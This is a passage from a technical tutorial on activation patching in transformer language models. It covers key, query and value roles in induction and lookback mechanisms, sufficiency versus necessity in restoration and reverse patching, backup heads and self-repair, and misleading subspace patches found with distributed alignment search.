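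One experiment exchanged "foo" and "bar" everywhere and left the sentences unchanged, which lowered Qwen's score by 7.18 nats. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole drop, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer. A more useful result came from copying only the value vectors at those tokens in layers 21 to 29, which reproduced 86% of the effect. Three of the 72 key–value groups in these nine layers (8 per layer) carried about half of the effect.

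Eight heads attend most selectively to the labels of matching sentences. Copying the values these heads read lowered the score by 2.16 nats, while copying the keys raised it by 0.56. The label's identity therefore reaches the answer through the value vectors.

In the other experiment, they kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, so a "foo" that had followed a compliment now followed a complaint. On prompts with six examples, Qwen's score fell by 2.87 nats. Vectors copied at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. The main text describes these vectors as keys, but the appendix table lists the patch as keys and values together.

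The clean separation between keys and values comes from the eight heads, where copying keys lowered the score by 0.55 nats and copying values raised it by 0.10. In these heads, the class clearly works through the keys. But these heads account for only about a fifth of the total effect, so the evidence that the rest also runs through keys is less direct.

The first experiment exchanges the labels without changing which sentences share a class, while the second changes a sentence but leaves every label the same. If the value vectors also carried the class in a form that affected the answer, copying them in the second experiment should have lowered the score.

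A control shows that the class matters, not just any change of wording. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the score moved by 0.08 nats, with an interval that includes zero, and every patch from this prompt had an effect of at most 0.06.

The label token stays the same when the sentence changes, so earlier attention must have brought the sentence's class to the label. Gao and Gao attribute this to about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23, which attend from each label back to its sentence. This is the first step of induction, with a class in place of a token.

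The Llama experiment copied keys and values together, in four bands of seven layers. Changing the sentence lowered the score by 0.23 nats. The two middle bands each accounted for 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the first band and 0.04 for the last. These add up to more than 0.23, so the bands must partly duplicate each other. This locates the class in the middle layers but doesn't separate the keys' contribution from the values'.

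To test the query side, they replaced the final sentence with one from the other class, which lowered Qwen's score by 1.33 nats. Copying the outputs of two heads at the last position, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, accounted for 0.53 of that drop. Copying the outputs of random pairs of heads from the same layers accounted for less than 0.05.

A head's output goes into the residual stream and could affect the answer in many ways, so Gao and Gao repeated the swap while holding later query vectors at their intact values. The effect fell to 0.14 nats when they held the query vectors of layers 24 to 29, and to 0.04 nats when they held those of layers 24 to 35. So 93% of the two heads' contribution depended on changes to later query vectors.

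The direction that the two heads write at the last position is almost perpendicular to the class direction at the label tokens (cosine 0.07), even though the model has to match the two. Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are different matrices, the two residual-stream vectors need not resemble each other as long as the resulting query and key have a large dot product.

The same label tokens can matter through their values in one head and through their keys in another. The model retrieves labels much more reliably when some label occurs more than once, and it carries a signal at the last position for whether any label is repeated. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this signal by attending evenly to all the labels. Copying in the value vectors for these heads from a prompt with no repeated label transferred 93% to 100% of the difference in the signal, while copying in the keys transferred 3% to 10%. So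 a statement that a token "acts as a key" needs to name the heads that read it.

### The key vector over the value token

Gao and Gao studied a relative of induction by copying changed vectors into an intact run. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, used restoration to test the key vector in induction itself. In their example, a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna", which the model should complete with "Oslo". It can do this only if the key vector at the value token "Oslo" carries information about "Anna".

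Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with hybrid models, which alternate full attention layers with less compute-intensive layers that are recurrent or attend to only a few preceding tokens. In these models the recurrent or local layers prepare the value token and the next full attention layer reads it, so a known boundary separates the two steps. They disrupted the preparation around the value token, then put one clean vector at a time into the attention layer that reads it. The table shows the loss from the disruption and the gain from each restoration, as changes in the logit difference between the right answer and a distractor.

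| Model | Loss | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored | Key at another position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent–attention pair | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −1.10 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79M parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318M parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 | not reported |

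Across seven settings, restoring the key vector recovered between 83% and just over 100% of the loss. In Qwen3.5-4B, tested on 200 pairs of prompts, it recovered 98.3%. The 83% comes from the 318M model and is the sum of the gains at two attention layers that Cheng and colleagues restored separately, so it isn't an ordinary recovery score. Another test on that model, with a single receiving layer and a different measure, gave 80.5%.

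Some of the controls are stronger evidence than others. The zeros for the query are weak evidence, because they are guaranteed if the disruption doesn't reach the query token before the attention layer.

The value control has the limitation shown in the fourth row of the toy table, since a disrupted key may leave the value token with too little attention for its value to matter. The key result is better evidence, because restoring the key vector recovered nearly all of the lost score with the value vector still disrupted, so the disrupted value was good enough. Restoring a key vector at another position lowered the score in the smaller models, perhaps because a better match there takes attention away from the right token.

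These percentages refer to the information the disruption removed, which is about the preceding token. They don't measure how information about "Oslo" itself reaches the answer. That word stayed in the prompt, and we still expect its information to travel in the value vector. Testing that would require a corruption that changes the word, as Gao and Gao changed their labels.

The recurrent layers that prepare the value token also have query, key and value vectors, and a short convolution mixes a few preceding tokens into each. Cheng and colleagues removed the preceding tokens' contribution from one kind of vector at a time, on prompts where an earlier word decides between two candidates. In the 79M model, the clean logit difference was 3.12. It fell by 3.46 when they removed the contribution from the query vectors and rose by 0.11 when they removed it from the value vectors. The 318M model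 gave a similar result. So the earlier context mostly enters through the recurrent layers' query vectors and then acts through the key vector in the attention layer.

In another of their experiments, the key and query both changed, as in the last row of the toy table. They started with a small model that could look up the label of a word that had appeared in the prompt. They then retrained only the embeddings of certain words so that, for example, "pleasant" would retrieve the label stored with "wonderful". To locate the new ability, they copied vectors from the retrained model into the original.

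| Vectors copied from the retrained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| Values | 36.1% |
| Keys | 50.6% |
| Query | 62.0% |
| Keys and query | 100.0% |

Retraining had changed both the queries and the keys. Patching in either one alone helped a little, but the full ability needed both. A researcher who patched only the keys would have seen a weak effect and might have looked for the rest of the mechanism in the wrong place.

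The looser matching also caused errors. When a long prompt contained 15 other words from the same category with a conflicting label, accuracy at finding the exact word fell to 20.8%. Replacing the key vectors at the conflicting entries with keys for words of another category restored accuracy to 100%, while replacing the value vectors left it at 21.0%. Copying conflicting keys into a prompt without conflicts lowered accuracy from 100% to 21.1%, while copying conflicting values had no effect. The evidence that the keys cause the errors is unusually strong because restoration and reverse patching gave consistent results, each with its own value control.

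### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Swapping whole residual vectors can also provide evidence about the three roles if the prompts are chosen well. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. In one story, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories for each swap.

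One proposal is that the model uses a "lookback". It first marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. One copy of the mark, at an earlier token, serves as an address, and another copy, at a later token, serves as a pointer. To retrieve information at the later token, the model forms the query vector from the pointer and the key vector from the address. The value vector carries the payload, which is the information stored beside the address.

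To test this, they asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains, and it answered "coffee", the second drink. The other prompt had new drinks and put Carla and her cup first, so the model answered "tea", the first drink. They copied the vector at the last token from this prompt into the original run. The model answered "tea" when they copied the vector after layer 56, and "beer" when they copied it between layers 34 and 52.

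Like the 12 in the adding network, "beer" is not the right answer to either prompt. The copied vector must have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The last token holds a pointer to the drink before layer 52 and the drink itself after layer 56. A score that only measured whether "coffee" had disappeared would have missed this difference.

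Other swaps tested the address. Prakash and colleagues swapped in the vectors at the two drink tokens from a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. At layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". In their account, the vector at a drink token holds both an address and a payload, so the swap changes the key and value vectors together. The result shows that the information is at the drink tokens, but not which of these two vectors carries it.

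Swapping the vectors over the characters and objects had the same effect at layers 20 to 34, but only when the vectors over the drinks were held fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer both changed and still matched each other. The toy head behaves the same way. If we multiply both the query and the first key by −1, the match score is still 3 and the output stays at 0.905. If we multiply only one of them by −1, the score becomes −3 and the output becomes −0.905.

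Prakash and colleagues found the opposite case when they added sentences stating whether Bob could see what Carla was doing. They copied in vectors from a story in which one character could see the other, to find the layers where this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the vectors over the added sentences worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying them over the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, neither swap worked alone, but the two together did. They conclude that in these layers the added sentences hold the address and the question and answer tokens hold the pointer, so changing only one creates a mismatch.

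These experiments identify the information more precisely than the key and value patches do, since they distinguish "the first drink" from "tea". But they provide less evidence about the attention vectors, because they swapped whole residual vectors, or selected directions within them, and never a query, key or value vector by itself. Prakash and colleagues also compared the weights with the directions they had found. In the later layers, some heads' query matrices read strongly from the directions that hold the pointer, and some value matrices read from those that hold the drink. This fits their account but is only correlational. A direct test would copy only the key vectors at the added sentences and only the query vectors at the later tokens, in layers 24 to 31.

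## When one restored state is not enough, or not needed

In the stories about Bob and Carla, two swaps at layers 24 to 31 each failed alone but succeeded when made together. A researcher who tried only single swaps would have concluded that neither set of tokens matters at those layers.

Restoring one clean state while everything else stays corrupted tests only whether that state is enough to recover the answer. The network may still use a state that fails this test, and the clean network may be able to reach the answer without a state that passes.

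### Circuits that need both parts, or either one

Suppose a component C reads two others, A and B, and only C directly affects the answer. The table covers one circuit in which C needs both A and B to be clean, and another in which it needs at least one of them to be clean. In the table, 1 means a clean state and 0 means a corrupted one.

| A | B | How to produce this combination | C = A and B | C = A or B |
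|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Restore A in the corrupted run, or corrupt B in the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Restore B in the corrupted run, or corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, restoration starts from the first row, where A and B are both 0. Restoring either one alone leaves C at 0, so a sweep that restores one component at a time finds only C. Reverse patching starts from the last row, where A and B are both 1. Corrupting either one changes C to 0, so the sweep finds all three components.

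In the OR circuit, restoring either A or B is enough, so restoration finds A, B and C. Corrupting only A or only B has no effect because the other is still clean, so reverse patching finds only C. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe restoration as a test of whether a state is sufficient to bring the answer back, and reverse patching as a test of whether the state is necessary to keep the answer.

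For block inputs, A and B are usually two positions at the same boundary. Restoring one position in the corrupted run then produces exactly the same run as corrupting every other position in the clean run, because all later computation depends only on the vectors at that boundary.

Many components fit neither circuit. The next table adds a circuit in which A and B each supply half of the answer, and another with three parts, any two of which are enough.

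| Circuit | Gain from restoring one part | Loss from corrupting one part | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either part enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two of three parts needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the third kind an ADDER gate and use both directions to tell the first three kinds apart. They class a connection between two components as AND if only reverse patching finds it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do.

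They checked this on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same component. Cutting one AND connection changed the output about as much as cutting two. Cutting one OR connection had little effect. Cutting two ADDER connections did much more damage than cutting one. Almost all the OR connections came from components with the same function, as we would expect if those components can replace each other.

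This sorting depends on the threshold used in each direction. A looser threshold for reverse patching returns extra connections, which makes some ADDER connections look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers of connections from the two directions. The last circuit in the table is a harder problem because single swaps find none of its parts in either direction.

Restoring a state can also recover the output without revealing earlier components that the network needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even though the head and both embeddings are still corrupted, because the neuron's clean output already includes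 their effect. Reverse patching, which puts corrupted activations into the clean run, shows that the clean run needs the embeddings, the head and the neuron.

### Interaction effects

The difference between loss and gain is an interaction effect: it measures how much more a component matters when the rest of the network is clean. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive it from causal mediation analysis. For a component $M$ and a score $Y$,

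$$\text{INT} = \big[Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean},\,M \leftarrow \text{corr}}\big] - \big[Y_{\text{corr},\,M \leftarrow \text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corr}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from reverse patching and the second is the gain from restoration. A reverse-patching estimate therefore equals the restoration estimate plus the interaction. Both estimates depend on the rest of the network, so neither measures the component's importance on its own.

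Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both numbers for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs from the names task, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, behaves like part of an OR circuit. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop.

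Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring any one of them did almost nothing, but all nine ranked among the top 26 heads by the loss from corruption. They help only if later heads can use their output, but a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. This may also be why Zhang and Nanda missed the S-inhibition heads when they ran restorations with random names.

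The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_B$ the same difference for everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ an average matrix of second derivatives of the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

The interaction is therefore zero if the later network responds linearly, and usually small if the two prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoration and reverse patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt in the names task contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

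Scores for single heads also don't add up to the effect of a group, and they can't predict whether that effect will change sign when other heads are corrupted. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known names circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because those heads then favoured the wrong name.

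### One task across many tokens

When a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt, single swaps can fail in both directions, as they do in the circuit that needs two of three parts. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new input. They copied in vectors averaged over ten prompts for a different task and counted how often the model performed that task on the new input.

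From layer 4 onwards, a simple probe identified the task from the vector at the last example token with 100% accuracy. But copying either that vector or the vector at the first token of the new input transferred the task 0% of the time at all 28 layers. Replacing the last example token's vector with zeros at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%.

At layer 8, Cheng and Zhang copied the vectors at all the example tokens at once from capitals prompts into prompts about repeating a word, and the model wrote the new word in capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Copying only the vectors at the examples' output tokens gave 94%, while copying only those at the input tokens gave 0%. The next table shows how transfer, averaged over three pairs of tasks, depended on the number of output positions copied.

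| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Each example is separate evidence of the task, so the examples left in place preserve it. Replacing half of the output positions rarely changed the task, so the model isn't just following the majority. The number of positions replaced matters more than the exact arrangement of the copied vectors. Shuffling the vectors among the positions still gave 55% transfer, compared with 95% for the same pair unshuffled.

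The 96% figure comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer also failed completely between the task of writing a word in capitals and the task of writing it in capitals with a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the example tokens carry a template for the output's format, not an abstract description of the task.

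Their layer-by-layer tests also covered only two positions, and neither was the last token of the prompt, from which the model makes its prediction. Restoring the state at that token alone may therefore be enough, as it is in the lookup task below.

### One position, several layers

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied what the recurrent layers of a hybrid language model contribute when it looks something up in its prompt. Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and the model has to give the value of one key.

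Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Zeng and colleagues call each run of three recurrent layers a "block". Because "block" can also mean a single layer, these runs are called groups 0 to 7 here.

To find where the lookup happens, they cut the network off after each layer in turn and predicted the answer from there. Performance stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19. They then tested group 4 (layers 16 to 18) in two ways.

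First they removed the group's contribution by setting its mixer outputs to zero at every position. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the logit difference between the right value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Layer 19's attention to the right entry also fell, from 0.83 to 0.06. Attention layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer. This compensation was weaker in a format that states each value before its key, where accuracy fell to 0.76.

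Then they transplanted group 4's mixer outputs at the final position from a prompt with the same list but a different question. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99 of 100 pairs. Transplanting any other group's outputs did not change any answers, and neither did transplanting group 4's outputs at the list positions instead of the final position.

So group 4 determines which entry the model looks up, although the model can answer correctly without it. These results are consistent because, as Zeng and colleagues explain, later recurrent groups carry a weaker signal about the question. That signal is enough when group 4 is removed, but when a transplant makes the two signals disagree, the model follows group 4's stronger one.

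Replacing any single layer of the group was not enough. The best one changed 0% of the answers and raised layer 19's attention to the other prompt's entry to only 0.10, compared with 0.78 for the whole group. The three layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so replacing one leaves the other two favouring the original question. Copying the block input of layer 19 at the final position would have replaced all three contributions at once, which is one reason to start a search with block inputs.

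In Granite4.0-7B, a hybrid from another developer, changing most of the answers required transplanting two recurrent groups. The model looks up the answer at attention layers 25 and 35, and each has its own recurrent group before it. Transplanting the first group moved layer 25's attention to the other prompt's entry but changed only 3% to 6% of the answers, because layer 35 still looked up the original entry. Transplanting both groups changed 90% to 100% of the answers, depending on the prompt format. A researcher who tested only the first group and looked only at the answers would have missed its effect on layer 25.

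Zeng and colleagues next tested whether group 4 affects layer 19 through the layer's query vector or its key vectors. They recomputed the layer's attention, taking either the query or the keys from a run without group 4. They then measured the log attention on the correct entry minus the average log attention on the others.

| Vectors that layer 19 uses | Difference in log attention | Right entry gets the most attention |
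|---|---|---|
| Query and keys from the intact run | 5.45 | not stated |
| Query without group 4, intact keys | 1.36 | about half of prompts |
| Intact query, keys without group 4 | 4.80 | all prompts |

Group 4 therefore acts mainly through the query.

To find where group 4 gets its information, the researchers ran both prompts up to the second-last token and copied the recurrent states of group 4's three layers from one run to the other. The model then processed the receiving run's own final token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying the states of group 0 or group 3 redirected none.

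Copying the residual-stream vector that enters group 4 at the final position also redirected none. At that point the information about the question is in the recurrent state that group 4 has built up from earlier tokens, and not yet in the final token's vector. A sweep over block inputs at the final position would show the information arriving within these layers, but not that a recurrent state had carried it there.

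Group 4 also has more than one source. Its output still redirected the answer when Zeng and colleagues removed any one of groups 1, 2 and 3, but not when they removed all three.

Removing group 0 reduced accuracy to 0.01, so it seemed essential. To find out what it contributes, Zeng and colleagues changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and restored group 0's output at the changed token. The model answered "red" again in 98% of cases. Exchanging the keys of two entries and restoring their outputs also gave 98%.

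However, restoring the input embeddings, which turns the prompt back into the original, worked in 100% of cases. The 98% success rate is therefore not evidence that group 0 computes anything new about the pairs.

In a further test, Zeng and colleagues replaced group 0 with a linear map that treats each token separately, and accuracy returned to 1.00. With this map, the model predicted ordinary text much less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 44.7 instead of 10.6. So for this lookup task, the model needs group 0 mainly to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can read.

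The gap between what is enough and what is necessary varies with the model. Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted the groups that determine the lookup in six Qwen3.5 models, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Groups | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 98% |
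| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 35B, mixture of experts | 3 | 0.34 | 75% |

In the 27B model, no single group redirected the answer, but five together did. The model still answered perfectly without any of them. The 35B model, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, depends much more on its three groups, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model can compensate for missing groups.

Zeng and colleagues also exchanged groups between model families, using fitted linear maps to translate the vectors. Granite4.0-1B scored 0.01 without its group and 0.92 with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Replacing both groups of Granite4.0-7B with the one from Qwen3.5-9B gave 0.94. The opposite exchange worked poorly for the larger pair. Qwen3.5-9B, cut off after layer 19, scored 0.46 with Granite's two groups, 0.35 with none and 0.75 with its own. The part that transfers well is therefore a complete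 computation in one model, but another model may divide that computation between two groups and an attention layer.

### Backup components and counterweights

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of compensation early, in *The Hydra Effect*. They replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer's logit. After they replaced layer 18's output, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than before.

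For most layers and prompts, corrupting a layer reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though the corruption could also disrupt later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation by later layers in this work at about 70%, which would make a component that normally adds 1 to the logit appear to add only 0.3. Reverse patching can still detect such a component but badly underestimates its contribution.

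McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less after the replacement. The answer can therefore survive because other components raise its logit more or lower it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these two effects, and a third from the final normalisation, after removing attention heads that retrieve information. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the network compensated for 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components raising the answer's logit more.

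It is less clear whether backup components switch on when another component fails. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of it is a "counterweight" already active in the clean run. Removing a component tests only one strength of its signal, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds steadily in proportion to the signal.

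Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that account for about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons from their clean value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later neuron or other internal direction contributed to the verdict. A straight line described the response well:

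$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might also fit. They chose directions that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share with negative slopes may differ elsewhere.

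Some of this opposition is part of ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so weakening that layer also weakens the correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain its backup heads in the names task.

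Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested directly whether those backup heads carry the answer. Setting the outputs of GPT-2 small's three name movers to zero lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these backup heads at their clean-run outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

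The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their response grew as more were removed. This fits a gradual response better than a switch, but the freezing test shows that the response matters either way.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results were more mixed when they used corrupted states instead of zeros. Three of the backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were corrupted. Another, head 2 in layer 11, normally harmed the answer by 0.36 but helped by 0.24 when the name movers were corrupted. Which heads count as backups may therefore depend on how the researcher disables the name movers.

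To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, both in the intact network and with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main component is removed. Outside this well-studied circuit, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

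### Testing groups in both directions

Testing every combination is rarely possible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so researchers have to choose which groups to test. The following order keeps the number of runs manageable:

1. Restore each site alone in the corrupted run, then corrupt each site alone in the clean run, using the same prompt pairs. Record the logit difference as well as accuracy.
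2. Compare the gain with the loss at each site. A loss without a gain suggests that the site needs a partner, while a gain without a loss suggests that something else can replace it. If both are near zero, keep the site on the list until the group tests are done.
3. Restore groups of positions at one boundary. Start with all of them and leave out tokens by role, such as all example outputs. Compare each successful group with random groups of the same size.
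4. To test several layers at one position, swap the outputs of their mixers or MLPs, not their block inputs, since each copied block input would overwrite the one before.
5. Corrupt the same groups in the clean run. If corrupting two sites together costs more than the sum of their separate losses, each was probably covering for the other.
6. With the main site corrupted, measure what each later component contributes to the logit difference and compare this with the clean run. Hold the components that changed at their clean-run outputs. If the answer gets worse, they were compensating.
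7. Repeat the single-site tests with the main site still corrupted, to find components that matter only in its absence.

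## When a restoration works by a route the network does not normally use

Every restored run mixes vectors from the clean prompt with vectors from the corrupted one. In the two-block recall network, for example, restoring the value token at boundary 1 puts "3, after C" right after a vector that holds B. No prompt produces that pair, because the 3 is marked "after C" only when the token before it is a C. The mismatch is harmless there because block 1 never compares the two positions. In a trained network, a later component might respond to such a mismatch, and the clean answer could then return by a route that the clean run does not use.

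How much a restoration mixes clean and corrupted activations depends on the site. When we restore the output of one attention head, the residual stream at the same position and the other heads in the layer still come from the corrupted prompt. When we restore a block input, the whole stream at that position is clean, and only the other positions remain corrupted.

Mixing, like the interaction effects between components, matters only if later computation is nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction in 129 small transformers whose weights came from a program compiler instead of training. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. Tests of patching methods on compiled networks may therefore miss problems that occur in trained ones.

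### Whole vectors and chosen directions

A whole-vector restoration at least inserts a vector that the network really produced, on the clean prompt. But a block input holds the token's identity and much else, so researchers often want to swap only the part that carries one feature. They choose one or more directions and replace the vector's component along them:

$$x' = x + PP^{\top}(x_{\text{clean}} - x)$$

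Here $x$ is the corrupted vector, and the columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying by $PP^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along these directions. If they span the whole space, $x'$ equals $x_{\text{clean}}$ and the patch replaces the whole vector. Otherwise $x'$ is part clean and part corrupted, and the network may not produce it on any prompt.

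This is called subspace patching. Prakash and colleagues used it in some of their story experiments. A common way to choose the directions is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $P$ by gradient descent until the patched runs give the desired answers.

### A direction that works where the whole vector does not

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a chosen direction can mislead. For example, a component's state might be two numbers. The first, which they call "causally disconnected", varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second, which they call "dormant", is the component's output but is 0 on every natural input.

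Let the clean state be (1, 0) and the corrupted state (−1, 0). The difference between them is (2, 0). Patching along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$x' = (-1, 0) + \big(d \cdot (2, 0)\big)\, d = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

and the component now outputs 1. The table compares this with other patches.

| What we restore | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
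| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

The component outputs 0 in both the clean and the corrupted run, so it can't be what makes their answers differ. The whole-vector patch correctly shows this. The diagonal patch changes the output because it takes the difference between the prompts from the disconnected coordinate and writes it into the dormant one.

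Swapping in the other direction doesn't expose the problem. Patching the corrupted state into the clean run along the same diagonal gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so a researcher would see the feature apparently switch on and off as predicted.

The last two rows of the table also fit another interpretation, that the component contains two active directions that always cancel. The two diagonals are perpendicular, and their effects of 1 and −1 add up to the whole-vector effect of 0. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation but think it unlikely that trained networks often contain strong features that cancel almost exactly.

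### The same effect in GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and then maps them to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The output matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the hidden values along any direction in that space has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues used the task about John and Mary. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the later name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. That information travels through the residual stream, and earlier work had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP. They nevertheless trained one DAS direction in that MLP's hidden state and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token.

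They then copied states from a prompt with the first two names in the opposite order. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Site | Whole vector | Trained direction | Trained direction without its null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
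| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole vector slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its null-space part, which has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, the three patches had roughly the same effect. No direction there is null for all later components, so for this row Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers' query matrices map to zero.

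The directions were tested on new names and sentence templates, so memorised examples don't explain the MLP result. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones had an even stronger effect. Since a random MLP has learned nothing about names, a successful direction patch is poor evidence that a trained MLP has learned anything about them.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend patching the stream itself, because everything the network has computed at that position passes through it. This is a reason to patch block inputs, but some directions in them may still be misleading.

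### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as discoveries about how the network represents information and argue that removing the null-space part is an unreliable test.

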